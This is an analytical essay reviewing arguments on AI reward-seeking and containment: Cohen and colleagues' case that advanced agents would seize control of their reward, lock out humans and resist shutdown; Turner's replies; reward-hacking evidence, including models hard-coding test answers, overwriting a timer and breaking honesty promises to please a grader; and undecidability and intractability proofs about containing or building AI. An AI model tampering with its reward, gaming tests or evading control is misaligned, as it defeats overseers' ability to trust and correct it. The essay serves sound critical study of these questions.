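The theorems about expected utility don't specify what an agent's utility function contains. Some researchers suggest that a system trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, will come to have reward itself as its goal. It might then stop doing its task and seize control of whatever delivers the reward, which is called wireheading.

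In 2022 Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *AI Magazine* that very advanced agents would take control of their reward, with fatal results for people. Their paper, "Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward", relies on six numbered assumptions. Four of them contain "likely" or "probably", so the argument is closer to a chain of premises than to a theorem.

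### The box and the camera

Cohen explains the argument in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In his example, a magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 that represents how good the world is. A camera films the box, a program reads the number from the picture, and an agent receives that number as its reward. The agent has to learn for itself how its actions affect the reward.

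Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen so far. On the distal hypothesis, the reward equals the number on the box. On the proximal hypothesis, it equals the number the camera sees. The assumptions are roughly:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent will form hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as people do.
2. An advanced agent that plans under uncertainty is likely to understand the costs and benefits of learning, and to act rationally on that understanding.
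3. It is not likely to have a strong built-in bias against the proximal hypothesis and in favour of the distal one.
4. Testing which hypothesis is true costs little, according to both.
5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules an achievement out, it is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough choice of actions.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a weaker one in a game, if winning is possible.

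Assumptions 1 and 3 imply that the agent thinks of both hypotheses and takes both seriously. Assumptions 2 and 4 imply that it tests them, perhaps by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, so the distal hypothesis is false, and from then on the agent tries to maximize the number the camera records.

The surest way to do that is to show the camera a 1 and permanently prevent anyone from interfering. Assumption 5 implies that some way of gaining that much control probably exists, and assumption 6 implies that people would probably fail to stop the agent. The agent would also keep seeking more security. Cohen says that if more energy could cut the chance of losing the reward from one in a million to one in ten million, the agent would use that energy, which people need to grow food.

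The interviewers asked why the agent wouldn't just edit its own memory to record a perfect reward, which sounds much easier than taking over the world. Cohen answered that people would notice and switch the agent off, so it would also have to secure the computer.

Whether the agent benefits from running a test depends heavily on assumptions 3 and 4. Suppose the box usually displays 0.6, the agent gives up one unit of reward to run a test, it cares about its next million rewards, and it gives the proximal hypothesis a probability of 1 in 1,000. If that hypothesis is true, controlling the camera would raise each reward by 0.4, so the test has an expected gain of about 0.001 × 0.4 × 1,000,000 = 400 units. But the expected gain would be less than the one unit given up if the agent cared about only its next ten rewards, or if it gave the proximal hypothesis a probability of one in a billion.

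Cohen accepts both exceptions. He thinks a chess program probably wouldn't satisfy assumption 3, because "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a hypothesis about a computer on Earth that checks who has won. He has also designed a pessimistic agent that avoids assumption 2 by judging each plan by the worst outcome it finds plausible.

### From "under these conditions" to "unavoidable"

The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* kept the qualification "subject to several assumptions". Cohen and Hutter's popular article in The Decoder called the assumptions plausible and concluded that people would have no energy left to survive on. On Twitter, Cohen wrote that "under the conditions we have identified" an existential catastrophe is "not just possible, but likely". The Independent quoted that sentence under the headline *'Existential catastrophe'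 caused by AI is likely unavoidable, DeepMind researcher warns*, which omits the conditions.

Motherboard, part of Vice, went further and ran a headline about a paper "Saying AI Will Eliminate Humanity". DeepMind then said that the paper had listed Hutter's affiliation with the company in error, according to Vice's *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper*.

Cohen also used the paper to estimate the risk, in an essay for a prize competition run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker. The question was how likely an AI-caused existential catastrophe is if human-level AI arrives by 2070. Cohen gave deliberately optimistic probabilities to the routes by which humanity might survive:

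| Route to survival | Probability |
|---|---|
| Governments ban dangerous agents and enforce the ban | 20% |
| A smaller group stops everyone from deploying them | 28% |
| Almost nobody is careless enough to run one | 3% |
| At least one of the six assumptions fails for every such agent | 10% |

These add up to 61 percent, which leaves at least 39 percent for catastrophe, and the essay claims a risk above 35 percent. Adding the routes as if they never overlapped can overstate the chance of survival, but any route missing from the list counts as catastrophe, as it does in the survival stories of Cappelen and colleagues. The essay also treats human extinction as certain if the assumptions hold, although most of them are only claims about what is likely.

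The last row matters most for the 2022 argument. Raising it from 10 to 50 percent would bring the total to 101 percent, and the method would then set no minimum on the risk.

Cohen urged readers to take the argument seriously because computer scientists had certified it as "valid" in peer review. Commenters objected that reviewers mainly check that a paper is competent and interesting. Even if a careful reviewer found the argument logically valid, meaning that its conclusion follows from its assumptions, that would not show that real agents meet those assumptions.

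### Two meanings of "maximizes reward"

"This system maximizes reward" can mean that training has shaped the system into one that earns a lot of reward, or that the system is aiming at reward. In a 2022 essay, "Reward is not the optimization target", Turner argued that people slide from the first meaning to the second.

A simple training method called REINFORCE shows the difference. After the system takes action a in situation s and gets reward R, the method changes the numbers θ that define the system by:

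Δθ = α × (R − b) × ∇<sub>θ</sub> log π<sub>θ</sub>(a | s)

Here π<sub>θ</sub>(a | s) is the probability that the system takes that action, the last factor is the direction of change that makes the action more likely, α is the step size, and b is a baseline such as the average reward. A reward above the baseline makes the action more likely next time, by an amount that depends on the size of the reward, even if the system has no representation of R.

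Turner imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the robot was doing at the time, such as recognizing rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later worked out what the button does and pressed it, it would turn itself into a robot that presses buttons, and less rubbish would get picked up. A robot that cares about picking up rubbish therefore has a reason to leave the button alone.

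A common reply is that training selects for agents that get high reward, so it will eventually select for agents that want it. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. And evolution selected people for having descendants, but few make that their aim.

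Cohen thinks evolution is a poor guide because it is slow and is shaped only by what has happened. Sperm banks, for example, are too recent for evolution to have produced people eager to use them. A training algorithm with a model of the world could prepare an agent for situations that have never occurred.

Cohen's main reply to Turner uses the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, the agent must work out early on what raises the score in each new game, and then act on what it has learned. Cohen says it must therefore treat some observation as evidence about its goal, and that it can tamper with that observation. He doubts that anything could get far more reward than any person could without trying to get reward. He describes an agent that just wants to win at chess as having a huge bias towards the distal hypothesis, so for him the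 disagreement is about assumption 3.

A commenter on Cohen's essay compared the agent to a monk who knows that narcotics would feel wonderful but doesn't take them. Assumption 1 makes the agent good at forming hypotheses but doesn't specify what the agent wants. Cohen answered that his assumption covers what the agent *will* consider, including where its reward comes from, and that an agent pursuing reward for some deeper reason would behave the same way.

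That answer doesn't quite deal with the monk, who has considered the hypothesis and has no wish to act on it. The test with the piece of paper has the same problem. Someone who wants a warm room can hold a match under the thermometer and learn that the reading depends on the temperature at the thermometer, not in the rest of the room, but they won't conclude that they wanted a high reading all along. Likewise, the agent's test shows that the distal hypothesis predicts reward incorrectly, but this changes the agent's plans only if it was already aiming at reward, whatever that turned out to be.

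Cohen and his co-authors write about agents that choose actions to maximize expected future reward. Applying their argument to real AI systems requires the further premise that training will produce agents of this kind, and the six assumptions don't clearly supply it.

### Agents that plan

In the essay where he dismissed the counting argument for scheming, Turner also attacked a passage in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom wrote that reinforcement learning typically creates a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal, and that such a system tends towards wireheading as it becomes more intelligent. Turner called this nonsense. He said that in the most useful modern methods, reward only controls how strongly training changes the system, and that reinforcement learning has turned out to be one of the best tools for making AI behave well.

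A critic replied that Bostrom had been describing other methods. His book discusses programs that learn to estimate the future reward from each situation or action, and it seems natural to say that a program choosing by those estimates is seeking reward. This is even clearer for a system that uses a model of the world to compare plans by the reward they would bring.

Turner accepts that AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent with unlimited computing power, would maximize reward, and in 2023 he added a note limiting his 2022 essay to methods like REINFORCE that don't plan with a model. But he and his critics still disagree about AlphaZero, which searches through possible moves and uses a neural network to judge positions. Turner thinks the network determines AlphaZero's moves more than the search does, and that it may have learned to value something correlated with winning, such as capturing pieces,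 rather than winning itself. A critic answered that with enough search the program would find winning moves, whatever the network valued.

The 2022 argument is therefore stronger for agents that plan directly for reward. Developers train today's leading language models mostly with algorithms related to REINFORCE, so finding out whether those models aim at reward requires studying them.

### What reward hacking shows

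Language models often cheat on their tasks. A model asked to write a program may instead look up the answers the tests expect and hard-code them. People call this reward hacking, and some have taken it as proof that Turner was wrong.

In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner replies that "reward hacking" covers both specification gaming and reward optimization. Specification gaming is finding an unintended way to produce outputs that score well. Reward optimization is trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the code that calculates it. He says that almost all the observed cases are specification gaming, while his 2022 essay was about reward optimization. He cites an earlier experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead Claude step by step into altering its own reward function. Claude did so in far less than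 1 percent of about 33,000 trials.

The distinction isn't always clear. A commenter mentioned a model that was told to make a function run faster and instead overwrote the timer to return zero. In 2022 Turner argued that a system early in training would have no thoughts about reward for the training to strengthen. He has since given up that argument because language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and he now considers reward optimization more likely than he did then.

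Reinforcement learning seems to increase cheating. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares four models with their versions from before this training. In all four pairs, the trained version cheated more often, by 32 to 170 percent in relative terms. The trained models also more often mentioned facts that make cheating possible, such as that they could score well without knowing what the task was. These results fit both meanings, since a model could cheat from habit or because its goal is a high score.

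In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish reward-seeking from habit by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its work. If the model is acting from habit, the new belief should make little difference. They didn't simply state the grader's preference in the prompt, because models sometimes recognize this as a test and choose whatever they think the testers want.

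Instead, they trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented news articles, memos and other documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers double quotation marks in code and users who prefer single ones. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers compared:

gap = (rate of double marks when the grader prefers them) − (rate of double marks when the users prefer them)

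A positive gap means the model sides with the grader, and a negative gap means it sides with the users. For the coding results, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds so that rates near 0 or 100 percent could be compared fairly with the rest. The documents need to describe a conflict between two parties because a model given information only about the grader may assume that users want the same thing. As a check, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

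They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run for capability alone, with no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest and could finish its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each column, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

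| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On a set of 14 coding evaluations, the later versions also sided with the grader more than the earlier ones. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed much less during training. In a separate test, versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

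Højmark and colleagues also describe work by Anthropic on its model Claude Fable 5. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training.

These results are hard to explain if training produces only habits unrelated to reward. Whether the late version of o3 was honest depended largely on what it believed the grader wanted, so it was aiming at reward in at least one ordinary sense. But the evidence comes mainly from coding tasks and from versions of o3 without safety training, and the researchers can't rule out that something about the documents favoured one party.

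It also leaves open why the models follow the grader. A model might pursue the grader's approval as an end in itself, or as a way to protect some other goal from further training. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking. Cohen thinks the reason matters little while the agent is pursuing reward, but it could matter a great deal once the grader can no longer affect the model, because a model with some other goal would then have no reason to keep seeking approval.

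A model that wants the grader's approval may not want to control the grader. If it breaks a promise because it thinks the grader rewards finished work, it still finishes the work, whereas the agent in the 2022 paper covers the camera. Turner has proposed a stricter test, in which a model must choose between reward without the task and the task without reward. He would count a system as a reward optimizer if it chose the reward more than 70 percent of the time across varied tasks, tried to influence the reward signal itself, and had learned to do so from ordinary training. He predicts that no system will pass. The o3 experiment doesn't settle whether he is right, because it gave the model no chance to take control of its reward.

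## The undecidability proof that superintelligence cannot be contained

Cohen's argument about reward assumes that people would probably fail to stop an advanced agent once it was running. One way to avoid having to stop it is to examine its program first and run it only if it is harmless. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it is harmless. Their proof is a short application of ideas dating from 1936, and it establishes much less than the title claims.

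### The halting problem

Some programs finish, or halt, and others run forever. A program that counts down from ten and stops obviously halts, and one that keeps adding 1 to a number never does. Other cases are harder, such as a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, so the program halts only if the conjecture is false. Anyone who could always tell whether a program halts could therefore settle the conjecture.

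The halting problem is to find one procedure that can determine, in finite time, whether any given program halts on any given input. In 1936 Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no such procedure exists.

To see why, suppose there were one, called H. We could then write a program C that takes another program's code as its input and uses H to check whether that program halts when given its own code. C runs forever if H outputs yes and halts if H outputs no. When C is given its own code, it therefore runs forever if H outputs that C halts, and halts if H outputs that C runs forever. H is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

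A yes-or-no question about all programs is undecidable if no single procedure answers it correctly in every case. Many individual cases may still be easy to answer. For any one program and input, either a procedure that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which. Undecidability is therefore a property of a whole class of questions, and it makes no sense to call a single case undecidable.

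### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that the same difficulty affects almost every question about what programs do. If a property depends only on which output a program gives for each input, and some programs have it while others don't, then the question of which programs have it is undecidable.

One such property is doubling every number. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program does this. Given any program T and input I, we could write a new program that takes a number y, runs T on I, and outputs 2y if T halts. The new program doubles every number if T halts on I, and otherwise never outputs anything. We could then use the checker to determine whether T halts on I, for every T and I, which is impossible.

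The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines, which are easy to check.

### A program that does harm when another program halts

Alfonseca and colleagues use the same trick with harm in place of doubling. They suppose that a procedure Harm(R, D) can always work out whether running program R on data D would harm humans. They also suppose that there is a program, HarmHumans, that harms people and takes a finite time. For the warehouse robot, it could be an instruction to drive into the nearest person. They then define a program HaltHarm(T, I) with two steps:

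1. Run T on I.
2. Run HarmHumans.

Step 1 hurts nobody, because T runs on a Turing machine, an abstract computer with no contact with the outside world. People come to harm only if the robot reaches step 2, which happens only if T halts on I. So:

Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) is true exactly when T halts on I

If Harm always gave the right answer, it would solve the halting problem, so there is no such procedure.

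Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm, "and allows it otherwise". Such a strategy would need a working Harm function, so they conclude that "no single algorithm" can solve the containment problem in every case.

### What "contained" means

Containing programs ordinarily means keeping the harmful ones from getting out, even if that means holding some harmless ones too. The theorem uses a stricter sense, in which a containment procedure must stop every harmful program and release every harmless one. It doesn't rule out a procedure that never releases a harmful program, because a procedure that releases nothing achieves that. Another procedure could release only the programs that somebody has proved harmless, and would wrongly hold any harmless program that lacks a proof.

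Alfonseca and colleagues discuss isolating an AI completely, for example in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals. They object that people would lose the AI's enormous potential benefits. That may be a good reason not to isolate an AI, but it doesn't make containment impossible in the ordinary sense.

When Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) first posted the paper, they wrote in the abstract that "such containment" was impossible in principle. By 2021 they had changed the phrase to "total containment", which is closer to what they prove, but they kept the title.

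The Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, reports that the team had shown it would be "fundamentally impossible" to control a superintelligent AI. The narrower statement about "no single algorithm" comes near the end. Iyad Rahwan, a co-author of the paper, explains there that you wouldn't know whether the containment algorithm was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the AI, which makes it unusable. But we could give the algorithm a deadline and keep the AI contained if it hadn't finished by then. This wouldn't release a harmful AI, though it might hold back so many harmless ones that nobody would want to use it.

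Some later news stories went further. One Ukrainian site ran the headline *Невозможность создания абсолютно безопасного ИИ доказана математически*, or "The impossibility of creating absolutely safe AI has been proved mathematically". The site attributed the finding to a study in the journal that had published Rice's theorem in 1953. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out writing a safe program or proving that it is safe.

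### Undecidable, hard to verify and unsafe

"Undecidable" does not mean "unsafe", though the headline implies that it does. A robot whose only instruction is to drive into the nearest person is unsafe, and anyone can easily verify that. A second robot searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and drives into someone only if it finds one. If the conjecture is true, this robot is safe, but verifying that is as hard as proving the conjecture.

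Alfonseca and colleagues do give a reason to think checking a superintelligence would be hard in practice. A "busy beaver" is a very simple machine that halts after writing at least as many symbols as any other halting machine of its size. No single procedure can recognize busy beavers of every size, although for any particular size some procedure can. As of 2021, the best known five-state machine wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 other five-state machines remained unresolved. They argue that if machines that small are so hard to analyse, a superintelligence must be harder.

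An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof that no five-state machine can beat the known champion. This took decades, which supports the point about difficulty. But researchers study busy beavers because their behavior is extreme for their size, and engineers don't usually choose programs for that reason.

Alfonseca and colleagues are more careful at the end of their paper than in its title. They note that nobody can prove that opening an app on a smartphone won't start a nuclear war, yet people are confident enough to use their phones every day. They think it isn't obvious that the same "practical safety" would extend to superintelligence, and acknowledge that computability theory can't answer whether it would.

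### Can engineers check just the program they build?

In February 2021, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, which points out that engineers want to know about the particular program they have written, not about every possible program. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Researchers have proved that much larger programs, including an operating system, do what their designers intended. CSER compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, but we can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

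Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program, so checking it would mean checking all programs. Their reason is that both the machine and the world it deals with are arbitrarily complex. They argue that a machine able to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change would need a general-purpose programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. Proof methods that work for something like train scheduling would then be useless. They also quote Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine, one that can run any program.

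CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. The problems people want solved aren't arbitrary, and a machine that ran programs at random would hardly seem superintelligent. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but has reasons for choosing some over others.

The assumption answers part of the objection, because the theorem can apply even to a single machine. If one robot runs whatever program anyone gives it, including HaltHarm, no procedure can work out for every input whether that robot will do harm.

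But a machine that can run any program may still be unable to do harm. In the proof, running T harms nobody, and all the harm comes from step 2. Suppose the robot's computer can run anything, but a separate circuit cuts power to the motors whenever a person is within two metres. If the circuit works and the robot can stop within that distance, no program can make it drive into someone. Alfonseca and colleagues therefore also need their assumption that the machine's language includes an operation that harms humans.

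That assumption is much more plausible for a superintelligence that talks to people, since designers can't remove every sentence that might do harm in some situation. This is a serious worry, but it comes from how people respond to words, not from the halting problem. CSER agrees that complex AI systems may be very hard to predict in practice and considers this a great potential source of risk.

### Fox's objection to using Rice's theorem

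Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that Rice's theorem may not apply to traits such as intelligence and containment. The theorem covers only traits that are determined by a program's inputs and outputs, which Fox calls semantic. Two programs that always give the same outputs for the same inputs must either both have such a trait or both lack it. Fox calls all other traits syntactic.

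Fox suspects that intelligence is syntactic, because a version of ChatGPT that took a year to answer each question would seem less intelligent even if its answers were just as good. Containment may also be syntactic. A machine could write a secret in its memory, where someone might read it, and erase it before giving a harmless output, while another machine could give the same output without ever writing the secret.

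Fox is right that Rice's theorem alone doesn't settle these cases, but he also proves that syntactic traits can be undecidable. Alfonseca and colleagues used Rice's theorem to argue that we might not recognize a superintelligence, while their proof about harm uses the halting problem directly. The same method seems to work for Fox's version of containment. If running T on I reveals nothing, a machine that does so and then prints a secret will leak the secret exactly when T halts.

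Fox also thinks there are experimental reasons to expect containment to be undecidable. In five role-playing experiments, Yudkowsky pretended to be an AI in a box and tried to persuade the person guarding it to let him out, using only chat. He succeeded in three. These experiments suggest that relying on a human guard could be unsafe, but they aren't evidence about whether a procedure could classify every program.

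### Building only from proved parts

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no procedure can check an arbitrary AI for a desired property, and conclude that developers shouldn't build arbitrary AIs. They propose starting from a finite set of components already proved to have the property, and combining them only by operations proved to preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, and there is no limit to the number of different systems that can be built.

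They illustrate this with halting. One layer of an ordinary neural network always finishes its calculation, and so does any finite stack of layers. If the input has L bits, we could in principle check all 2<sup>L</sup> possible inputs. But a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels already has about 10<sup>236</sup> possibilities, so checking them all is infeasible, even though the problem is decidable.

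Melo and colleagues therefore suggest adding a judge, a program that examines each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a safe default. This guarantees acceptable outputs without checking every input in advance, but they admit that the main difficulty is writing a judge that can recognize harm.

A language model run in a loop, as in an agent that keeps choosing its next action, is also no longer guaranteed to halt. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the agent to stop after a set number of steps. They point out that this would make the agent's alignment decidable but wouldn't make the agent aligned.

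The proposal is sensible, but safety is harder to preserve than halting when components are combined. Suppose one component of the warehouse system turns off the lights to save power, and another steers the robot by camera. Each might be harmless alone, but together they could cause the robot to run someone over. A proof about the whole system would have to cover how the parts affect each other and the people around them.

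### Two undecidability papers from 2026

Both papers extend the earlier reasoning to systems that change themselves. The first, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), begins with the objection that real computers are finite. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that we could check any one fixed finite system by exhaustive search, although this may take impossibly long, as it would for the roughly 10<sup>44</sup> positions in chess. But he uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem, a 1950 result about finite structures, to show that no procedure can always work out whether a safety property holds across all possible finite configurations.

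He presents this as an answer to Melo and colleagues, because a system that rewrites itself might become any of those configurations. It is a weaker answer to their actual proposal, which is to build only systems of a restricted kind.

Next, he considers a rule Φ that turns each version x of a system into the next version, Φ(x). He proves that, under certain conditions on Φ and on the safety property, no procedure can correctly determine for every x whether the update leaves the system's safety status unchanged. He describes this as Rice's theorem "one level up", applied to the property of staying safe instead of to safety itself.

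He also proves that if a checker tests only finitely many inputs and accepts any system that handles those correctly, some series of updates will pass every time and always be wrong on an input just outside the tests. He doesn't suggest that such a series is likely to arise by accident.

His practical conclusions are much stronger. He writes that only narrow AI can be certified safe forever, and that better engineering won't eventually produce verifiably safe AGI (artificial general intelligence). He argues that using one AGI to supervise another wouldn't help, because the supervisor would need to be certified too.

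The step from the theorem to narrow AI doesn't work as stated. The theorem shows that no single procedure can certify every system, which doesn't imply that nobody can certify a particular system that keeps changing. Suppose a robot rewrites its route planner every night but can't alter the circuit that cuts its motors near people. One proof about that circuit could cover every future version of the robot, even if the robot never stops changing.

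Gumbau Mezquita allows for something like this when he discusses restricting which changes a system can make, but he considers it a sacrifice of generality. In his paper, a system is fully general only if it can modify itself without restriction, and one that no longer changes what it computes counts as narrow. By that definition, a machine that could do every human job but couldn't rewrite its own code would be narrow AI. Most readers would call it general, so they are likely to read his conclusion as much broader than it is. He does say that his result "does not imply that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe".

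*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) considers an automated gate that should accept a proposed update to an AI agent if it is a real improvement and reject it otherwise. The proof that no gate can do this in general uses a very simple score: a program gets 1 if it halts and outputs 1 on input 0, and otherwise gets 0. The current agent scores 0. The proposed replacement runs the gate on itself, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. So the gate either accepts a replacement that is no better or rejects an improvement.

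Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's. They add an explicit example of a program that defeats the gate, which they compare to an AI gaming its evaluator. They also prove that an easier task, always finding one improvement in a list of proposals that contains any, is impossible. Letting the gate make random choices doesn't help if it still has to be right at least two thirds of the time on every proposal.

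They then show how to get the guarantees back. If the score counts only what a program does within a fixed time, and the list of proposals is finite, the gate can run them all. The program that games the gate no longer works, because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself, which would exceed the time limit. The researchers checked their three main theorems, including this one, in Lean.

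However, the guarantee covers only the time-limited score. Suppose an agent can do ten tasks correctly, but all too slowly to count, so it scores 0. An update makes it fast at one task, leaves eight slow and breaks the tenth. The gate accepts the update because the score rises to 1, even though the agent can now do only nine tasks correctly. After five such updates, the agent scores 5 but can do only five tasks. This example involves neither undecidability nor an adversarial program.

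Moser and colleagues recommend repeating the tests periodically with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss. They say their theorems don't rule out self-improvement or useful gates for restricted settings. The theorems also don't cover a gate that consults a person, and Moser and colleagues call this a design lesson. But it means only that the proof doesn't apply to human reviewers, who might make as many mistakes as the automated gate.

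## The proof that human-level AI cannot be learned from data

People also cite a theorem to show that machine learning will not produce human-level AI, let alone a superintelligence. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) write that they "formally prove" that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable, meaning it would take an astronomical amount of time and data. They call this the Ingenia theorem, after an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia. The theorem is about learning from data in general, and applying it to human behaviour depends on changing the meaning of a symbol.

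### What "NP-hard" means

Suppose a host is choosing whom to invite to a party and has to meet a list of demands, such as "invite Ana, or leave out Ben, or invite Cleo". Checking whether a given guest list meets every demand is quick, but finding such a list can be much harder. With 100 people to choose from, there are more than 10<sup>30</sup> possible guest lists, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every set of demands.

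Computer scientists usually call a method fast, and the problem it solves tractable, if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n<sup>2</sup> or n<sup>3</sup>. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a quick check can confirm a "yes", given the right evidence, such as a guest list. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The party problem is NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast method. This would follow from P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved.

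A problem can be NP-hard even though many cases of it are easy. If every demand has only two parts, such as "invite Ana or leave out Ben", then inviting Ben means inviting Ana, and the host can follow chains of such steps until they either satisfy every demand or contradict each other. This method is always fast.

### Dr. Ingenia's problem

Dr. Ingenia wants to build an AI that behaves like a person. She can repeatedly draw examples from a distribution D, and each example pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it. Situations are strings of n bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B<sub>s</sub> contains the ones people might display in situation s. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that:

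Pr<sub>s∼D</sub>[A(s) ∈ B<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>| / |B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like, and |B<sub>s</sub>| / |B| is the probability of doing so by guessing. Ingenia only needs to succeed with probability δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) can be tiny, as long as each stays above 1/n<sup>d</sup> for some fixed d once n is large.

Suppose there are eight possible behaviours and two of them are human-like in any given situation. Random guessing picks a human-like behaviour 25 percent of the time. If n is 100 and ε(n) is 1/n<sup>2</sup>, Ingenia's program needs to be right only 25.01 percent of the time.

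Van Rooij and colleagues make the imagined engineer's job easier in other ways too. Her data contain no errors, she can use any learning method anyone will ever invent, and they grant that a suitable program exists. They argue that real engineers, who work with messy text from the internet, must have a job at least as hard as hers.

### How the proof works

The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Here the data are pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is 0 or 1. Exactly one of these is true:

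- Perfect: some fast program of length at most k predicts y from x every time.
- Chance: no program of length at most k is right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2<sup>n<sup>1−c</sup></sup>, where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

For large n, the extra term in the second case is so small that the best available program is barely better than a coin toss. The task is to work out which case applies. Hirahara (2022) proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that this task is NP-hard under randomized reductions.

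Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose a fast learning method M solves Ingenia's problem.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance, treat each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, and run M on those data.
3. Do this many times, test the resulting programs on new pairs, and keep the best one.
4. If it does noticeably better than guessing, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

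M should find a program that beats guessing in the perfect case, where there is a pattern to learn, but not in the chance case, where no such program exists. M would therefore provide a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance, so M cannot exist if there is no such method.

From this, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that it is "false and misleading" to claim that AGI is inevitable in the foreseeable future. They call any system companies build in the next few decades a "decoy", which may look human-like but will be wrong in exponentially many situations. They also argue that building separate models of language, perception and reasoning wouldn't help, because a fast way of joining them would be a fast way of building the whole.

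### One letter, two meanings

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) traces the mistake to a change in the meaning of D. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce Ingenia's problem with D as the distribution of human behaviour, but their proof allows D to be any distribution that a fast process could generate.

The switch happens when step 2 gives M the data from Perfect-vs-Chance. M is supposed to learn from examples of human behaviour, but these data may have nothing to do with people. A method that learns human behaviour well could fail completely on them, and then step 4 would give the wrong answer. The contradiction follows only if M can learn from every D, as the paper's appendix requires.

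Written without the shared letter, the two claims are:

- Proved, given standard assumptions: for every fast learning method, there is some distribution that it fails to learn.
- Needed: every fast learning method fails to learn the distribution of human behaviour.

Similarly, no key opens every lock, but it doesn't follow that no key opens my front door. The proved claim isn't surprising, since, as Guerzhoy points out, computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn from examples.

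The double use of D matters because the proof and the conclusion are about different meanings of it. Van Rooij and colleagues also use δ both for Ingenia's chance of success and for the constant written as c above, but this is harmless because the argument doesn't depend on confusing the two.

Guerzhoy tests the proof by applying it to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and test image classifiers. If we replace "situation" with "photograph" and "human-like behaviour" with "correct label", every line of the proof otherwise stays the same, so it would also prove that learning to classify ImageNet photographs is infeasible. But neural networks have classified them well since 2012.

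Guerzhoy offers a simpler case for anyone who insists that the networks managed this even though it is infeasible in general. In this case, a program has to learn whether the average brightness of an image is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. That is certainly learnable, yet the same proof would rule it out. The proof uses no facts about the data, so it applies to easy learning problems as well as hard ones.

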